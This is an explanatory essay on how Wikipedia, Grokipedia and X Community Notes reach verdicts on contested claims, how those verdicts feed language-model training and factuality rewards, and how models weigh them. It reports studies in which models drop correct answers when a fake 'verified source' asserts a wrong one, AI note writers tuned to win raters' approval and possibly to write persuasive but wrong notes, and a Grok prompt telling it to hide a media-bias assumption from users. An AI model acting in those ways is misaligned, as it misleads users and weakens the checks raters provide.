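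Two studies from 2026 examined the text of the articles. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four AI models to rate the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia tended to favour politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia tended to favour socially liberal ones. The absolute figures mean little because the models differed so widely; Claude rated only 25% of articles as neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9% as neutral. The comparison between the two encyclopedias is more reliable, since all four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased.

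*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares Grokipedia's biographies with Wikipedia's, using a classifier that estimates whether a sentence's writer supports conservatives or liberals. Both encyclopedias report, for example, that Governor Mike DeWine signed an abortion ban in Ohio, but Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". In February 2026, the classifier rated Grokipedia's biographies as more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats.

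Koch and Posztos suggest that this happens because the model writes about each politician as that politician's supporters would. When they compared biographies with voting records in Congress, more conservative politicians had more conservative biographies on both sites, but the relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Favouritism towards Republicans doesn't seem to explain this, and biographies of Republicans whose races had attracted money from Musk's political committee showed no clear extra shift. The researchers concede that their classifier can't always distinguish taking a side from describing one. If their explanation is right, the problem is that Grokipedia lacks hostile editors to delete flattering phrases.

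None of these studies measured how often Grokipedia is wrong. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, reviewed Grokipedia articles and found that passages that departed from Wikipedia lacked supporting citations or introduced misleading or opinionated claims. Renée DiResta, who documented the stalled notes in Los Angeles, writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that her Grokipedia entry falsely accused her research team of censoring 22 million tweets. These are selected cases, so they can't provide an error rate.

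Wikipedia and Grokipedia differ most clearly in how they handle corrections. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 225,496 suggested edits to Grokipedia. Grok had been approving about three-quarters of factual suggestions, often within minutes, until it stopped approving or rejecting any around 24 April 2026. By August, about 13,000 suggestions were waiting, including one to add that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. The public log had also begun to show earlier, accepted edits as rejected, even when the articles included them. Aleksandra Monakhova of the Russian news site RB.RU later reported that Grok had resumed reviewing, starting with pages such as Barack Obama's.

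Wikipedia's articles go out of date too, but no single party can stop everyone from correcting them, and readers can see in an article's history when it was last corrected. For a few months, Grokipedia's unchanged text reflected neither agreement nor a search for new evidence, so a model would have been wrong to treat its stability as a sign of reliability.

### Political pressure on editors

Because Wikipedia works in the open, its opponents can also see where to apply pressure. In April 2025 Ed Martin, then the federal prosecutor for Washington, questioned the Wikimedia Foundation's tax-exempt status. That August two Republican committee leaders in the House of Representatives, James Comer and Nancy Mace, wrote to the foundation about alleged organised manipulation of articles, particularly on Israel. They asked for records that could identify editors who had faced disciplinary action.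 Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus 'Bias' Complaints* (2025) argues that Congress has no constitutional authority to investigate a private website's editorial decisions. The Polish and Croatian cases show that the concern about organised editing had some basis, but exposing volunteers' names is a poor remedy.

By July 2026 the foundation had a former diplomat, Bernadette Meehan, as its chief executive and was spending more on lobbying and on protecting volunteers from harassment, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the Internet* (2026). Some governments outside the United States have sent editors to penal colonies, and in 2024 a court in Delhi ordered the foundation to disclose details of three editors whom an Indian news agency was suing.

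Pressure of this kind can make an article less reliable without directly changing its text. If editing on one side of a dispute carries a risk of exposure or prison, people on that side will stay away. The remaining editors will then agree more easily, and their consensus will look the same as one reached through real argument.

Wikipedia can also lose dissenters by blocking them. Twin Cities News Talk's *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (2026) reports that it blocked Sanger in June 2026 after he campaigned to reform its treatment of bias. House investigations into alleged bias were under way at the time. Sanger had tried to set up a project to change how articles represent political parties, religions and nationalities. Britta Gustafson, who has edited the site since its first year, writes in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules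 Mostly Work, Actually* (2026) that his proposal was allowed but that he broke the rules by recruiting followers to support it.

The rule against recruiting is sensible because it guards against self-selected majorities. But critics accuse Wikipedia of driving out conservatives, and when it blocks the best known of them, even for good reasons, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether agreement on political articles comes from the evidence or from which editors remain.

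### Signs of a reliable article

A large number of editors is a good but crude sign of reliability. In Greenstein and Zhu's comparison, heavily revised articles had less slant, but three people who revert each other for a month can also produce a long history. The number of people who have recently made substantial changes is more informative. An error can last for 15 years on a page that five regulars control, as the one about the Warsaw camp did.

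Mixed views help when editors accept the same standards for sources. Steinsson's *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* traces how the English Wikipedia's articles on pseudoscience and conspiracy theories changed over two decades. Many at first treated fringe ideas as respectable alternatives and now call them false, partly because editors who defended those ideas lost disputes over the rules and then left or were banned. The articles became more accurate as the range of opinion among their editors narrowed. This is consistent with the research on polarised teams, because liberals and conservatives who both accept a court record can correct each other, whereas an astrologer and an astronomer may have no source in common. A model therefore can't measure an article's reliability by counting its editors' viewpoints.

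The quality of the sources matters most, because it limits what any group of editors can achieve. An article based on several independent academic reviews deserves more trust than one based on last week's news, and both deserve more trust than one that cites a single book in a language few of its editors read. The model can check the sources more directly than the editors' politics, because the references are on the page. It can also look for a dispute tag, read how an RfC ended, and see whether the closing editor recorded a serious minority view.

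None of the studies gives a likelihood ratio for Wikipedia's verdicts on contested claims. To get one, researchers could collect old RfCs about facts that have since become clear, such as death tolls and authorship, and compare the RfC outcomes with what is now known. They would need to include the RfCs that went stale, or the sample would contain only the disputes that editors found easiest to settle.

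## How verdicts reach language models, and how models now write them

A language model can repeat a Wikipedia verdict without consulting Wikipedia, because it learned from the article during training. Developers have also graded models' answers against Wikipedia and rewarded the ones that agreed with it. A model with a search tool can look up an article, or the sources behind a Community Note, while it answers. AI systems now also write about half of the Community Notes that X publishes.

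### Wikipedia in training data

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Wikipedia makes up a tiny share of such collections, but developers have usually given it extra weight. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that Wikipedia supplied about 0.6% of the text OpenAI collected for GPT-3 but 3% of the text used in training. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average, but covered less than half of the general web pages in the collection.

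Meta also used Wikipedia to choose other training text. For *LLaMA* (2023), Touvron, Lavril and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish web pages that Wikipedia cites from random ones, then discarded pages from a large web crawl that didn't resemble the cited ones. Wikipedia editors' views about which sources are reliable therefore influenced what the model learned from the rest of the web.

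Companies rarely publish such details about their leading models today. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, followed the older pattern. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks made up about 0.1% of the text in the main stage of training, but about 7% of one of the mixtures for the final stage. AI companies still want Wikipedia's text. Kitson (2026), in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, reports that Jimmy Wales wants them to "pay their fair share" for the millions of requests their software sends to Wikipedia. Several large technology companies have already signed agreements.

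Preparing text for training can remove much of what would help a model assess a verdict. Meta's team deleted hyperlinks, comments and formatting from its copy of Wikipedia, which dated from the summer of 2022. A model might therefore be trained on the claim that the dam collapse killed 40 people, but not on the source of that figure, any tag marking it as disputed, or any later change by editors. Alex Lum, a long-serving Wikipedia administrator, warned in Information Age that software gathering text for AI can pick up wrong or slanted wording. If editors correct the wording a week later, the model may keep the old version until its developers retrain it.

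It is hard to tell how strongly Wikipedia's wording affects a model's answers, because newspapers and other websites make many of the same claims. Researchers could train two small models on the same text, except that Wikipedia and its copies would be removed from one model's training data. They could then compare the models' answers on disputes where Wikipedia's wording differs from that of most other sources.

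### Factuality scores that treat Wikipedia as correct

Wikipedia has also served as an answer key. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) grades long answers, originally biographies, one claim at a time. Suppose a model writes that an engineer "was born in Vienna in 1921 and designed the dam". A language model splits this sentence into three claims, about her birthplace, her year of birth and the dam. Software searches her Wikipedia article for the passages closest to each claim, and a model decides whether those passages support it. If the article confirms the birthplace and the year but credits someone else with the dam, the answer scores two out of three, or 67%. A model's overall score is its average over many biographies, excluding any it declined to write.

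ChatGPT scored 58% when people did the checking. That result is dated, but the method's assumptions still matter because later work built on the method. Min and colleagues assume that the reference text doesn't contradict itself and that nobody would dispute whether it supports a claim. Both assumptions are reasonable for most birth dates, although Wikipedia articles sometimes contradict one another. The score also treats a true claim missing from the article the same as a false one.

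On a contested claim, the score depends on how editors have worded the article. If the article on the dam collapse gives only the government's death toll of 40, a model that answers 65, the newspaper's figure, loses a point even if the newspaper was right. If editors then add that figure after a request for comment, the same answer might gain the point.

The score can also serve as a training reward, because a computer can calculate it. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had a model write several answers to each question and scored them with a version of FActScore. They then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. Its error rate in biographies was 58% lower than that of Llama-2-Chat, a Meta model of the same size. The evaluation, like the reward, used Wikipedia as its reference, so the 58% measures closer agreement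 with Wikipedia. For biographies, such agreement is probably close to accuracy. On contested claims, the same training would teach a model to adopt the verdict of Wikipedia's editors without teaching it when not to.

Researchers have since moved towards checking claims with web searches. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) did this with Google. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used a search-based score as part of the reward for a reasoning model. Rewarding accuracy alone encouraged the model to give less detailed or less relevant answers, so the team also rewarded detail and relevance. The rate of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23 percentage points across six tests.

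A search-based reward depends less on one community's wording, though Wikipedia articles often appear among the search results. It also treats whatever the search returns as correct. The leading companies generally don't publish which sources they check answers against in training, so outsiders can't tell how much those checks still depend on Wikipedia.

### Web search at answer time

Search gives a model evidence that didn't exist when its training ended. In *COMMUNITYFACT*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps, using posts with a published Community Note written in 2025. An AI system extracted 15,992 claims about politics and finance, in five languages, from the posts and their notes. It labelled a claim false if the note refuted it and true if the note supported it. The researchers then gave ten models the 3,578 most recent claims and compared the models' answers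 with the labels.

Web search raised the scores of all three models that could use it. On a scale that gives true and false claims equal weight, Grok-4.3 scored 54 out of 100 when it answered directly, 72 when it reasoned first and 84 when it searched. Gemini-2.5-Flash rose from 68 to 78 with search, and GPT-5-nano from 38 to 76. The best current systems are much stronger than these models, so the scores matter less than which sources the models consulted.

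The models often used different sources from the note writers. For English claims, the notes frequently cited government websites, Reuters, *The Guardian*, Wikipedia and posts on X. Gemini relied heavily on general search pages, YouTube and Reddit. The researchers scored the overlap between each model's sources and the notes' sources from 0 to 1. They then gave the models the links from the notes and let them search further.

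| Model | Overlap, own search | Overlap, with the notes' links | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 0.62 | 0.94 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.13 | 0.56 | +1.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.7 |

The two models that relied more on the note writers' sources improved. Gemini didn't rely on them more, and chance could explain its small decline. Grok improved while citing fewer pages, about 14 per claim instead of 22, so the links seem to have helped it ignore poor material.

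But the links and the labels came from the same notes, so a model that opens a note's source is likely to reach the note's conclusion, which is scored as correct even if the note is wrong. When the researchers checked a sample of the claims themselves, they agreed with 90.3% of the labels. Some disagreements were about contested framings, such as the status of Kashmir. With nearly a tenth of the labels in doubt, a two-point gain is good evidence that models agree more with note writers after reading the same sources, but weaker evidence that they become more accurate. Claims settled later by a court record or an official count would make a better test.

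Sometimes a model can't use the best source. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a bot that drafts notes about US elections. State and local government websites frequently block automated visits, so the bot often has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official has already announced.

### How models respond to authority

When a search returns a verdict, the model has to decide how much weight to give it. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) studied how models respond to expertise by giving 11 of them multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They added one line below each question in which a person, such as a professor or a high-school student, endorsed one of the answers. Each field had four levels of expertise, and the endorsed answer was correct in some versions and wrong in others.

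Models generally followed senior endorsers more than junior ones. On one set of medical questions, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% right without any endorsement. A board-certified physician's correct endorsement raised this by 38.1 points, and a physician's wrong endorsement lowered it by 35.6 points. A wrong endorsement from a first-year medical student lowered it by only 1.9 points. The physician's wrong endorsements also made the model more confident, meaning it concentrated its probability on fewer answers.

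The mathematics results are harder to interpret. The researchers read the models' probabilities for each option without letting them work through the problem in writing. With no endorsement, the models got only 18% to 36% of these questions right. One of them, Qwen-2.5-14B, did 11 to 19 points better after wrong endorsements, so the endorsement line must have affected its answers in some way unrelated to expertise. Because the models couldn't work in writing, the study also can't show whether reasoning models would still defer after reasoning at length.

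In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models to answer trivia questions in their own words, then repeated each question with a note attributing a specific wrong answer to "the verified source". Seven of the models abandoned between 44.7% (GPT-5.4) and 87.5% (Grok-4.20) of the answers they had previously got right, while Gemini-3.1-Pro abandoned 0.6%. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion changed fewer answers than a claim of verification.

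The same wrong answer was often much less persuasive when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert. Grok-4.20's rate of wrong answers rose by 79.6 points after the source's note and by 0.8 points after the user's claim. GPT-5.4's rate rose by 34.5 points after the source's note and fell by 3.1 points after the user's claim. Developers have worked hard to stop models from simply agreeing with users, a fault known as sycophancy, but a model that resists a user's wrong answer can evidently still adopt one from a misleading source.

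To test whether these tendencies are separate, Kumar and Chopra compared the average internal activity of open models on prompts in which a source endorsed the wrong answer with the average on prompts without an endorsement. The difference gave them a pattern associated with deferring to the source, and they found a corresponding pattern for users. In Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user pattern reduced it by at most 11. The separation isn't complete, because in OLMo-3.1 removing the source pattern reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user pattern did.

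Deferring to a verified source can be reasonable. A model may answer a trivia question correctly but with low confidence, and if a reliable source disagrees, the model should switch to the source's answer. The experiment shows that models can defer too much when the source is wrong, but not how much deference would be best overall. Kumar and Chopra also didn't test whether models without the source pattern would still learn from correct sources.

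Neither experiment used a community verdict. The endorsers in *Who Endorsed It?* were individuals, and Kumar and Chopra's source had no name. Mammen and colleagues mention earlier work by Koo and colleagues (2024), who told models that, for instance, 85% of people believed an answer, which is closer to a community verdict but is an opinion poll rather than the result of a procedure. A direct test would use both true and false claims and attribute each one to a published note, an unpublished draft, a Wikipedia article and an anonymous website. A model that weighed verdicts properly would give the most weight to the source with the best record on that kind of claim, and less weight to any source when it had strong evidence of its own.

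### X's interface for AI note writers

X admitted its first AI note writer to Community Notes in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme at X, describe how it works in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Members of the public can connect their own software to an interface that supplies lists of posts which may need a note. X picks these posts partly from users' requests for notes and partly from replies such as "@grok is this true?". In June 2026, the shortest list contained about 430 posts a day and the longest more than 24,000. The software can submit and delete notes and track their ratings.

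A new AI writer must first pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes, which look for working links, abusive language and opinion. After that, its daily limit depends mainly on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) ÷ all recent notes with enough ratings to count

A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. Of 65 accounts that began the process, 32 submitted notes for rating.

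Human raters still decide which notes appear. They see a label on AI-written notes, which need the same approval across camps as any other note. But AI writes a growing share of the notes they rate. X's own Community Notes team runs the largest AI writer, the Community Writer, which produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of published notes in June 2026.

The Community Writer is built to predict raters' approval. One component estimates which posts will get a published note. Two versions of Grok then research those posts and draft notes. One of them, CN Grok, had extra training on what people had previously found helpful. Other components discard drafts that raters would probably reject. After a note is submitted, another component checks its ratings every minute and can delete it after only three if it is doing badly. Raters therefore rate notes that software has already fitted to their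 past preferences.

AI writers took over much of the work within a few months. In late 2025, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes that became visible each day. Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them in the first three weeks of May 2026, and said that power was passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. In October, however, DiResta reported that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme, which fits Miller and colleagues' statement that the Community Writer uses several accounts. X's staff may still be unable to edit anyone's note, but their software writes more than half of the published notes.

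### How AI notes compare with human notes

R Street's study of 423,915 notes found that X published AI notes about twice as often as human ones. The difference was large even in politics, where X published 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human ones. Among notes that raters had settled as helpful or unhelpful, 88.8% of AI notes were helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. Raters were also less likely to complain that an AI note was argumentative or speculative.

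Raters' most common complaint was that the note wasn't needed. They gave this reason in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes and 42.4% of those for human notes. Some AI notes corrected jokes as if they were serious claims. R Street found that AI writers labelled every post they annotated as misleading, and attributes this to an interface that gives them no alternative. But X's developer guide lists a "not misleading" label, so the way people set up their AI writers may be partly responsible.

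R Street compared notes on different posts, which may favour AI writers because these writers choose from posts that users have already flagged. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) addressed this problem by comparing notes on the same posts. Their AI writer produced 1,614 notes over three months from November 2025, and they compared these with 1,332 human notes. X published 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes, the opposite of R Street's result.

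But the AI notes also had a disadvantage, because X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it. Human notes therefore usually came first and collected more ratings, with a median of 51 compared with 22. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all tended to rate the AI notes more favourably, though the difference was smallest among right-leaning raters. This is the fairest comparison, but it covers only one AI writer, and the difference in scores is small.

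Miller and colleagues found that 42% of posts with a published note had no human-written note. They conclude that contributors saw the AI's note and didn't feel the need to write another, but some contributors may not have seen the post or may not have investigated it. Human writers remain important elsewhere, since 30% of posts with a published note had no AI note, and Miller and colleagues say that people often do well on fast-changing topics.

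Asking people to improve an AI's draft hasn't worked well so far. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that only 1.8% of these collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, so the low figure may reflect a lack of raters as much as poor quality.

All these comparisons measure whether raters approved of the notes, not whether the notes were true. AI writers may be more accurate than people, or they may just be better at sounding neutral and choosing sources that raters like. Specialists could settle this by checking a random sample of published AI and human notes without knowing who wrote each one.

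### The circularity problem

The people who planned AI note writing saw some of these dangers. In June 2025, Li, De and colleagues, a team that included several of X's staff, proposed training AI writers on raters' feedback in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. A model would learn to predict how people with different views would rate a draft. Software would combine these predictions into an expected helpfulness score, and training would reward the AI writer for drafts with high scores. Li and colleagues warn that such a writer could become very good at writing persuasive notes that are wrong. They also suggest giving raters AI assistants to help them check notes, but admit that the assistants could make the same mistakes as the AI writers.

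Suppose the AI writer, the raters' chatbots and the models later trained on the notes all have the same wrong date for the flood photograph. The AI writer drafts a note with that date. Some raters ask a chatbot, which confirms the date, and they approve the note. X publishes it, and the next model learns from it that politically divided raters agreed on the date. The model becomes more confident in the date, although nobody has looked at any new evidence.

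A hypothetical example shows how much this can weaken a verdict. Suppose an AI system writes critical notes on 80% of the false posts it sees and 10% of the true ones, so a note alone has a likelihood ratio of 8. Raters who check the facts themselves approve 60% of its correct notes and 5% of its mistaken ones, so their approval multiplies the ratio by 12, to 96. If the raters instead ask the same AI system, they approve 60% of its notes whether the notes are right or wrong, so their approval leaves the ratio at 8.

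| How raters check | Combined likelihood ratio | A 50% suspicion after the note |
|---|---|---|
| Always for themselves | 96 | 99% |
| For themselves on one note in three | 11.5 | 92% |
| Always by asking the same AI system | 8 | 89% |

Independently checking a third of the notes restores surprisingly little, because most mistaken notes still get through as easily as correct ones. If the same AI system reads the note in the bottom row, its confidence shouldn't change at all. Treating the note as new evidence would be double-counting, which is harder to detect here because the note appears to come from people.

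Parts of the circle already exist, since CN Grok learned from past ratings and now writes notes that attract new ones. It is uncertain how often raters consult chatbots, because there seems to be no published figure. They have plenty of opportunity, because users ask Grok about posts in public and it usually answers hours before a note appears. Other companies' models may learn less from the notes directly, since Miller and colleagues say that X forbids using its content to train large general-purpose models. Those models can still find the notes' claims through search or in news reports.

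Outside evidence can still enter the process. AI writers in R Street's data frequently cited Reuters, the BBC and the Associated Press, whose reporters can interview witnesses and request documents. Raters can catch an AI's mistake if they read these sources rather than just ask for a summary. For a model, the cited source is therefore more valuable than the raters' approval of the note. Human authorship is a less reliable guide, because X's public data identify notes submitted through the AI interface, but a person can also paste in a chatbot's draft without saying so. Developers who want independent training targets would have to allow for this.

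### Wikipedia's rule against AI-written text

Wikipedia's editors have chosen a stricter approach to large language models (LLMs). On 20 March 2026 the English-language edition adopted a rule that "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The previous guideline had only forbidden editors to create whole articles from scratch with AI, according to Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stricter rules against AI-generated content*. Editors backed the change 40 to 2, according to Quartz.

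The rule has two exceptions. Editors can use AI to suggest improvements to their own prose if they review the changes and the AI adds no content. They can also use it to help translate articles from other languages if they know the original language well enough to check the result. Kitson reports that Wales doesn't trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly, but he thinks it could alert editors to news they might otherwise miss.

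The editors' main reason for the rule was that AI-written text often breaks Wikipedia's content policies. 404 Media also reports that administrators were struggling with a growing number of complaints about such text. The rule also helps anyone who uses Wikipedia as evidence, because a model that learns from Wikipedia is less likely to learn from another model's unverified output if editors write the text themselves and check the sources.

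The rule is hard to enforce, though. Style alone isn't enough to justify action against an editor, because some people naturally write like a chatbot. The rule also doesn't stop an editor from asking a chatbot which side of a dispute is right and putting the answer in her own words. The translation exception could bring in AI-written text from language editions with looser rules. Most importantly, editors depend on published sources, and Wikipedia can't prevent newspapers and academic authors from using AI. If several of them repeat the same AI-generated mistake, an editor could follow every rule and still put it into an article.

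## What a model should say when its evidence and a verdict disagree

Suppose Wikipedia's article on the dam collapse gives 40 deaths, and a model with a search tool has found a court record that lists 65 names. When a user asks how many people died, the model could answer 40, 65 or both. Model developers have published rules that affect this choice, and the US government has set conditions for the models it buys.

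### Published rules on contested claims

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) to help train its Claude models. Under it, Claude's confidence should follow evidence and sound reasoning, even if this puts Claude at odds with official scientific or government bodies, and Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Presumably Claude may also disagree with a Wikipedia article, since it may disagree with a health ministry.

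Another of their rules is that, on political and social topics, Claude should try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". This usually fits with the first rule, which governs how confident Claude sounds rather than how many views it describes. On the origin of COVID-19, Claude can describe both hypotheses and still say that a natural origin is more likely. If it didn't say so, a reader might think the two were equally likely.

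For factual claims, the two rules together lead to roughly these answers:

| Consensus? | The model's evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Supports the consensus | State the claim plainly |
| Yes | Contradicts it | Report the consensus, then the doubt and the reason for it |
| No | Favours one view | Describe the main views and say which has better support |
| No | Favours none | Describe the main views and say that the question is open |

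The rules conflict when it is unclear whose consensus counts. For example, raters on X deadlocked over the false rumour about Spencer Pratt's votes. If any widespread disagreement counted as a lack of consensus, Claude would have to present that rumour as one side of a debate. Askell and colleagues also ask for factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics, so the sensible reading is that consensus means agreement among people who have examined the evidence.

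The rule about perspectives and the need for calibration can also conflict in the second row of the table. Where a consensus exists, the rule gives Claude no reason to mention another view, but calibration may require it to express doubt. A model should be slow to conclude that everyone else is wrong. Askell and colleagues give reasons for caution in a related case, where Claude considers taking drastic action on its own. It often lacks context, can't always verify what it reads, may be the target of deliberate deception, and can repeat an error across many conversations. These are good reasons for the model to lower its confidence in its own evidence, but they don't justify hiding any doubt it still has about the consensus.

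Calibration helps little with moral disagreements. By default, Claude should avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do, and it can keep an opinion to itself without being dishonest. But Askell and colleagues count vague answers meant to avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice". Claude could therefore decline to say whether the death penalty is just, but it couldn't be vague about how many people a country had executed.

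OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, places more emphasis on who can change the model's behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. A user can ask for the best case for one side, but the model shouldn't shift towards the user's view because of hints in the conversation. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists separate rules, already in the February 2025 version, for taking an objective point of view and for presenting perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion.

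OpenAI has revised its Model Spec at least twice since March 2026. In August it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In October it reorganised the guidance around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with the previous one and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. One of the five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that followed this guidance would have to admit its doubts about the figure of 40 for the dam collapse.

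xAI has leaned further against deference. In May 2025 it began publishing Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The prompt for the version that replies to posts on X told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In July 2025 the prompt for Grok 4 told it to look for sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. It added that Grok need not repeat this to the user. Distrust of a particular outlet is reasonable if the outlet has a poor record. A blanket assumption about the media is much harder to defend, and a user who sees only the answer can't allow for it.

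The federal rules come from Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025. It sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts.

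The order ties uncertainty to the state of the information, so an agency has to decide which information is reliable rather than whose consensus counts. Wikipedia's editors argue about reliability constantly. A developer whose model always adopted Wikipedia's verdicts might face a complaint that it had built in the editors' political leanings. A natural defence would be to have the model name Wikipedia in its answer, so the user could see whose judgment she was getting. The order's only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which gives developers little guidance on most other disputes.

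### When "Wikipedia says" misleads

An accurate attribution can still leave the user with a false belief. Suppose Wikipedia gives a death toll of 40, but after reading the court record, the model assigns that figure only a 20% chance of being right. If a user asks how many people died and the model replies, "Wikipedia gives the death toll as 40," the reply is true, but the user will take 40 as the model's answer. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude must not create false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implicature, so this reply would break them.

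The same sentence is honest if the user asked what the article says. Askell and colleagues use tarot to illustrate this distinction. Claude can explain what a card means without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes clear that it is describing a practice, and the user can always ask what Claude thinks of it. But someone who asks for a death toll has given no sign that she only wants to know what Wikipedia's editors decided.

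Attribution can also make a claim sound better supported than it is. The figure of 40 might rest on one newspaper report, or it might have stayed in the article because editors ended a discussion without agreeing. "Wikipedia says" doesn't distinguish either case from a figure taken from several independent inquiries. "Fact-checkers on X found" would be more misleading, because the contributors are volunteers who rated a note's helpfulness.

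Suppose a well-calibrated model attributes 100 claims to Wikipedia, and it assigns each one a 60% probability of being true. If readers are then 90% sure of each claim, they will expect about ten to be false, but about 40 will be. Researchers could measure this gap by showing people attributed answers, asking how likely each claim now seems, and comparing their replies with the model's probabilities. They could then test which wordings reduce the gap.

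A model can often solve the problem in one sentence by giving the community's verdict, the evidence that conflicts with it and its own judgment. For the dam, it could write, "Wikipedia gives 40, but a court record lists 65 names, and I think the higher figure is more likely." The user can then open the record and disagree.

The model needn't mention every small doubt. Askell and colleagues describe a weak duty to volunteer information and a stronger duty not to deceive. A model that is 97% sure of a verdict can usually state it without a caveat. Once its estimate differs enough from the verdict to change what the user would believe or do, omitting the difference becomes deceptive. If the model has checked the original source and agrees with the verdict, it should normally cite that source, because the claim's credibility comes from the source.

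### Recording who asserted what

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes building attribution into a model's training data, with the aim of creating an AI system that makes honest predictions without developing goals of its own. Software would convert most ordinary text into records of the form "someone claimed x", with the author, venue and date. Only direct measurements, completed computations, proven statements and hypotheses would appear as plain statements about the world.

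For the flood photograph, the data might include one record that a user posted it as a picture of this week's flood, and another that a published note dated it to 2019. The system, called the Predictor, would treat "The photograph dates from 2019" as a hypothesis and estimate its probability from all the records. Both records can be true even though the two claims conflict, so the Predictor never has to learn one claim as a fact and then unlearn it.

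The design can also account for why people made a claim. A component called the Explainer suggests further hypotheses that may matter, and the Predictor averages over them. For example, the Explainer might suggest that the note's author had traced the photograph independently, or that she had copied a chatbot's answer. If the date is 98% likely to be right in the first case and 80% in the second, and the two cases are equally probable given the note, the average is 89%. A model that had only learned the sentence "the photograph dates from 2019" could not make this adjustment.

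Under this proposal, the model treats the attribution as part of the evidence and still gives the user a probability for the claim itself. A chatbot that answers only "a Community Note says 2019" leaves the user to work out how likely the claim is to be true. Bengio and colleagues also want training never to reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, including whether users like them. That would remove one incentive to agree with whatever is popular, although a record of a popular verdict would still count as evidence.

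The proposal by Bengio and colleagues sets out requirements for converting text into records but gives no finished algorithm, and the details matter a lot for contested claims. If 12 of 20 editors wanted only the official death toll and the closing editor ruled that the article should give both figures, "Wikipedia claimed both" would be a poor record of what happened. A better record would attribute the ruling to the closing editor and keep the 20 comments, with their reasons.

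The ideal probability can itself be wrong because of too little data, a bad starting probability or a poor model of the world. For example, if hundreds of web pages had copied Wikipedia's false account of the Warsaw camp and the Predictor failed to detect their common origin, it would give the false account a high probability.

They also require that nobody has selected the data adversarially. Recording claims as claims protects fairly well against a liar, because "she claimed x" is true even if x is false. It protects less well against someone who decides which claims stay in the record. The administrators who took control of the Croatian Wikipedia could block people who objected, so records taken from that site would contain too few objections.

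Finally, each hypothesis has to be either true or false. "This tax cut is a giveaway to the rich" is neither until somebody defines "rich" and "giveaway". The Predictor could estimate how many economists use each definition, but it offers no special insight into which ones people ought to use.

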